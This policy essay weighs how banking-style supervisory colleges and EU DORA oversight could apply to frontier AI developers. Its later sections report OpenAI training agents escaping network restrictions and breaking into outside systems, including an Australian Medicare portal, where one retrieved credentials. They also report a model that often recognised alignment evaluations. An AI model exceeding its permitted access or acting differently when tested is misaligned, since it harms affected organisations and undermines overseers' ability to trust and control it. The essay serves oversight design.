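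Other parts of the US government have stronger tools. In June 2026 the US barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* reported, and the EU responded by calling for cooperation. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw the models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls let a government decide who may receive a model, which is different from continuing oversight of the company that made it.

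In banking, the home supervisor normally sees more of the group than anyone else. But the EU, which would be a host supervisor for an American AI developer, has a clearer legal right to demand information than CAISI, the American body that would most naturally sit in a college.

### Europe's oversight of technology suppliers to finance

The closest existing arrangement to an AI college comes from financial regulation. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities jointly designate technology suppliers as critical to finance. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers depend on it for essential work and how easily they could replace it. The process starts with registers in which financial firms list their technology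 contracts, according to Spain's securities regulator (CNMV, 2025).

In November 2025 the three EU authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Each supplier has one of the authorities as its lead overseer. The overseer can request information, investigate, inspect and issue recommendations.

A joint examination team helps with this work. Under Article 40 of DORA, it consists of staff from the three EU authorities and from the national supervisors of the financial firms that use the supplier. An authority from the EU country where the supplier is established can join voluntarily. Officials from several countries examine one company together, under a coordinator from the lead overseer. In a banking college, by contrast, each supervisor usually examines its own part of the group.

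After an examination, the lead overseer can recommend changes. The supplier has 60 days to agree to them or explain why it will not. National supervisors can then press the banks and insurers that use the supplier to deal with the remaining risk. As a last resort, they can order those firms to suspend or stop using the service.

The lead overseer can also impose a daily penalty on a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an investigation, but not for rejecting a recommendation. The penalty can be up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in all.

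DORA also deals with the problem that host supervisors face when a foreign bank has only a branch. European financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. This gives the overseers a local company to deal with, although the parent may still hold much of the information they want. They can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, January 2026) reported that the regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list of critical suppliers included some EU subsidiaries.

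Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation under DORA in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. DORA allows suppliers to apply for designation rather than wait for the authorities to choose them. The officials gave no timetable, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list of designated suppliers.

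For now, the authorities reach AI developers mostly through the financial firms that use their models. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes a statement of 31 July in which the three authorities told these firms how to manage the risks of frontier models. Goodwin expects the firms to question their AI suppliers more closely and write stricter contracts.

Designation under DORA would give an AI developer something resembling a college, with a lead authority and a joint team from several host countries. The EU authorities extended the arrangement a little beyond the EU in January 2026 by signing a memorandum with the Bank of England and the UK's financial regulators on overseeing critical suppliers. But DORA exists to protect finance, so an overseer could examine whether banks would keep running if a model went offline or hackers broke into the developer, but not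 whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The American authorities, which would be the home supervisors of most leading developers, have no place on the team.

### The FSB and Anthropic's Mythos

In April 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) was also gathering information from its members about Mythos, a frontier AI model from Anthropic that had raised fears of autonomous cyberattacks. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported concerns that financial systems outside the US were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, said the FSB would share the available information so that everyone could work from the same facts.

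On 31 August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that the most immediate concern about frontier AI was its effect on cyber risk. He warned that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). He asked governments to support safe and responsible release as a priority. In October the FSB sent the G20 its final sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, according to Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026).

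None of this is supervision of AI developers. The members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) oversee banks, insurers and markets, and the FSB collected its information on Mythos from those members. The FSB has no power to demand documents from Anthropic or delay a release. When it announced Bailey's letter, it said it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". For a central bank outside the US, information pooled by other financial authorities was a substitute for access to the model.

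## What a college for one AI developer could and could not do

Applied to a single American AI developer, the Basel Committee's principles would work roughly as follows. A US federal agency would be the home supervisor, leading the college and overseeing the whole company, including research that never reaches customers. A core college of two or three foreign authorities would see detailed test results and incident reports, while a wider college would receive summaries. A separate crisis group would plan for a dangerous failure. Each authority would keep its own legal powers, and the college would take no binding votes.

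### Members

The banking model of staffing would carry over easily to AI. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on supervising each of the eight largest American banking groups. Only three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI, so similar teams would need between 45 and 120 people in total. Recruiting them might be harder than paying them, because developers want the same experts, but the British government has recruited some. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, the UK's AI Security Institute hired people from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models.

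The lack of a strong home supervisor is a bigger problem. The natural candidate is CAISI, but it tests models only by agreement with developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that CAISI also has no mandate to make developers report incidents. Neither does the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. A college led by either agency would mostly share what the company chose to disclose, unless Congress gave the agency more power.

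The Basel Committee's tests for choosing hosts would favour countries that matter most to the developer's business or depend heavily on its models. Many of these countries already have a suitable body. The UK, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Australia were among the founders of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, CEPA notes, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes. But the tests could exclude a country where the developer does little business but still causes harm. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, can reach computers almost anywhere. The home supervisor would therefore have to warn every country affected by an incident, including those outside the college.

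Host regulators would also have less to supervise. A developer can serve a country over the internet from data centres elsewhere, leaving the local regulator with no subsidiary to license or branch to inspect. That is a weaker position than British and Dutch supervisors had with the Icelandic banks' branches. But the regulator may still control access to the local market. It could require the developer to set up a local company, as the EU's DORA rules do for critical technology suppliers, or to report incidents as a condition of doing business.

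The EU could make this threat more credibly than a small country, where blocking a popular model might hurt local businesses more than the developer. Small countries could agree on the same conditions and enforce them together. The conditions would also have to cover models the developer uses only internally. Mehta notes that these are often its most capable models, and that product regulation mainly takes effect when a model goes on sale.

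China would fit badly into an American developer's college because the US and China are unlikely to trust each other with the confidential information that members share. A Chinese developer could have its own college, led by a Chinese authority and including countries that use its models, but the US would probably not join.

After a summit in September 2026, the US announced something narrower, a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments could use such a channel to warn each other that a model had escaped control, and neither would need to give the other access to its developers. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, can imagine sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks such as a model that could help build a biological weapon,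 according to CEPA. The channel could connect the home supervisors of American and Chinese developers. But each government would decide what to report, and might not want to reveal a weakness to its main rival.

### Measuring safety and sharing information

Bank supervisors can start from figures with agreed definitions, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets. If that ratio falls from 12% to 9%, a host supervisor knows that the bank has a smaller cushion against losses. AI has no agreed measure of safety like this.

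Mehta proposes three measures inspired by the Basel rules. One of them, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued aims that its developer did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model, A is how autonomously it can act, and R is how many of the world's users and systems it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the industry's most autonomous or most widely deployed system. Another measure adds up the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, adjusted for the experts' independence and access to the model. The last measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under adversarial and unfamiliar conditions.

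The adjustment for access matters to a college because host supervisors may have less access to a model than the home supervisor. An hour of testing with full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1, while an hour through the public interface has a weight of 0.2. A fully independent foreign institute that tests a model for 500 hours adds 500 to the total if it has full access, but only 100 if it uses the public interface.

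Mehta describes these weights as placeholders. The risk measure also scores autonomy and reach relative to the rest of the industry, so a model's score can fall when a rival releases a more autonomous system, even though the model itself is no safer. A very capable model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value for the reach of such models. Events at OpenAI support this precaution. Between May and July 2026, agents in its internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into outside systems, according to a UN scientific panel's brief cited in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

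A college could still be useful without an agreed measure like the bank capital ratio. Bank supervisors also share judgements about governance and risk culture, and even the risk-weighted assets used to calculate capital ratios are estimates. AI authorities could begin by sharing test results, incident records and the concerns of the developer's safety staff, then develop common measures as they learn more.

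Models that suspect they are being tested are harder to deal with. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended, in 96% of cases. This does not prove that the model behaved differently as a result, but good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. A bank can tidy up its accounts before an inspection, but its loans do not change because an inspector is looking at them. If five national institutes run similar tests and the model recognises all of them, the institutes' agreement adds little evidence.

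If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a college could partly make up for this by collecting evidence that does not come from tests. Its members could compare security breaches and other failures in their countries, and the home supervisor could examine the developer's records of what its AI agents did during ordinary work. This would reveal some problems only after they had caused harm, but it would not require a test that the model did not recognise.

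Some information would be too sensitive to share widely. Leaked bank records can start a bank run, but someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can use the model. Members would rarely need a copy of the weights, however, and could do the most sensitive tests on the developer's premises. Test findings would be harder to share safely, because a detailed report on how a model broke into software used by power stations could help attackers exploit the flaw as well as help defenders fix it.

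American secrecy laws could also leave some members of the college with less information than others. CEPA reports that the US has run a classified process for testing models since June 2026. The UK might receive some of the results because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network, but the EU is not a member. The EU's AI Office could therefore know less about developers' models than the British institute, despite having much stronger legal powers over the developers. The home supervisor could reduce this gap by telling all members what to fix without explaining how the model found the problem.

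A college for one developer could also miss risks that spread across the industry. Mehta warns that a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, might work on similar systems at several companies. Some authorities would probably belong to more than one college and could recognize a shared problem, but they would need permission to pass technical warnings between colleges.

### The home government's interests

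In June 2026 the US government showed how much control it has over American developers. An executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 19 days. The October 2026 analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

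In a college, foreign authorities could have asked for the reasons, and the US agency should have tried to answer within its legal limits. They probably would not have learned much. The US administration was still withholding information about its testing arrangements in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

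A government that refuses to publish information may still share it with foreign supervisors in confidence. Bank supervisors also keep many findings from the public, and Bradley describes the partnership between the British institute and the US government as "very robust". But the US government may have stronger reasons for secrecy than a bank supervisor has. It might want to keep a model's hacking abilities for its own agencies, or avoid giving foreign governments a reason to restrict an American company.

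Its willingness to share would probably depend on where the harm might occur. Agents that escape control can also hurt the home country. Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into, is American, so Washington has its own reasons to investigate such failures and warn others. It has less reason to pay for fixing a model that gives dangerous medical advice only in a language few Americans speak. Knowing about the foreign harm may not change its decision, as in the example of the bank whose failure would mostly hurt other countries.

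Hosts could rely less on the US agency by requiring the developer to report directly to every member. In a banking college, by contrast, the home supervisor controls much of the information about the parent company. A developer that wanted access to several markets could send the same incident report to all their authorities at once. The US government might still block the most sensitive information through classification or export controls, but it would no longer have to approve every routine warning.

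### Stopping a dangerous model

A host country can often ring-fence a troubled bank's local subsidiary, but it has no comparable protection against copied model weights. Once someone has published or stolen the weights, others can run the model wherever they have suitable computers, so seizing the copy in one data centre might not make the country much safer.

A model that runs only on servers the developer controls is much easier to stop. The developer can shut it down everywhere, and the withdrawal in June showed that a government can force a company to remove a model from the market. However, customers may depend on the model for important work. An AI crisis group could plan how hospitals and other essential services would switch to another model or manage without one, much as authorities write resolution plans for banks.

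The college would also have to plan for emergencies, because an AI agent could cause serious harm before officials in several countries had joined a call. Its members would need to agree beforehand on what would trigger a shutdown and who could order it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with stock exchanges, which set the threshold for halting trading in advance. They also want developers to show that they have used or tested their power to stop a system.

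Mehta suggests preparing plans for cutting off a model's network connections and revoking its access to other systems. College members could practise these plans together, but in a real emergency the developer or home supervisor would have to act without waiting for the rest of the college. A plan would also depend on someone recognising the emergency. OpenAI's engineers, for example, saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

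### The Australian Medicare breach

Between those dates, another OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it accessed non-public parts of Medicare's statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

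Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public.

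Services Australia staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the security flaw was real. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

| Period in 2026 | Delay | What could have shortened it |
|---|---:|---|
| 19 June to 12 August: the breach happened, and OpenAI later recorded it | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring at OpenAI |
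| 12 August to 10 September: OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for notifying affected countries |
| 10 to 19 September: the warning moved through the Australian government | 9 days | A direct contact for urgent AI incidents |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but that he now thought it was better to share partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

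A college modelled directly on banking would not have prevented the 29-day delay, because an American supervisor could not have told Australia about a breach that OpenAI had not reported. A useful rule would have required OpenAI to notify both the US supervisor and the affected country soon after discovering a suspected breach, then update them as it learned more. With a three-day deadline, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

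Australia could introduce this duty without a college, and its government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. The rule would have to cover unreleased models and define which incidents count. OpenAI's agents also retrieved data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but the company judged that this fell below its threshold for disclosure because the data appeared to be public. It did not explain the threshold, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny based largely on other outlets' reporting.

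A college could have helped after OpenAI reported the breach. If Australia's AI Safety Institute had been a member, OpenAI or the US supervisor could have called a named official there instead of relying on a public inbox. Services Australia would still have needed time to confirm and fix the flaw, but the rest of the government could have started checking other systems sooner.

The US supervisor could also have checked OpenAI's account. In its first email, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. By 28 September, when OpenAI apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it had found that the model had retrieved credentials, according to the explanation that Gibson reproduces. Australia could not inspect the company's internal records, but a home supervisor with the right powers could have done so on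 its behalf. It could also have looked for links with other cases. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

The college could have done little about the first 54 days, because its members can share only what someone has noticed. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Closer supervision in the US might have led to an earlier investigation of the suspicious traffic in May, but only if the supervisors had recognised a danger that OpenAI's engineers had missed.
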